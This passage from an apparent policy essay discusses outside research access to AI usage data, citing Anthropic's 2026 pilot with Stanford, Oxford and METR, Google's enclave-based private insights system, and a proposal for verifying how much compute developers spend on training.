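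Anthropic's pilot in spring 2026 covered how people use Claude, not how the company trains it. Three outside groups took part, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). They designed their own studies and ran them through Anthropic Insights, a tool that looks for patterns in millions of conversations while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that the company audited the data it shared and that it published aggregate results.

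This arrangement lets outsiders choose the questions, which they can't do when a company decides what to publish. But Anthropic supplied the tool and did the privacy audit itself. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system for analyzing usage data that offers stronger verification of its outputs. Outsiders can inspect its code and confirm that an enclave is running only that code, subject to the known weaknesses of enclaves. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use confidential data, but this work, like Google's system, doesn't cover training.

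Anthropic could extend its pilot to training records without new cryptography. For example, researchers could ask what share of R&D compute went to failed runs, and the company could return a single percentage.

A first trial of the compute proof would need more preparation but could also start small. A developer that rents its chips could commit to the logs of a modest training run before it begins, and the cloud company could sign for the hours. After an enclave produced its result, evaluators who already work inside the company could compare the signed hours with the real records. They could also test the system's weakest point by trying to hide a second run from it.
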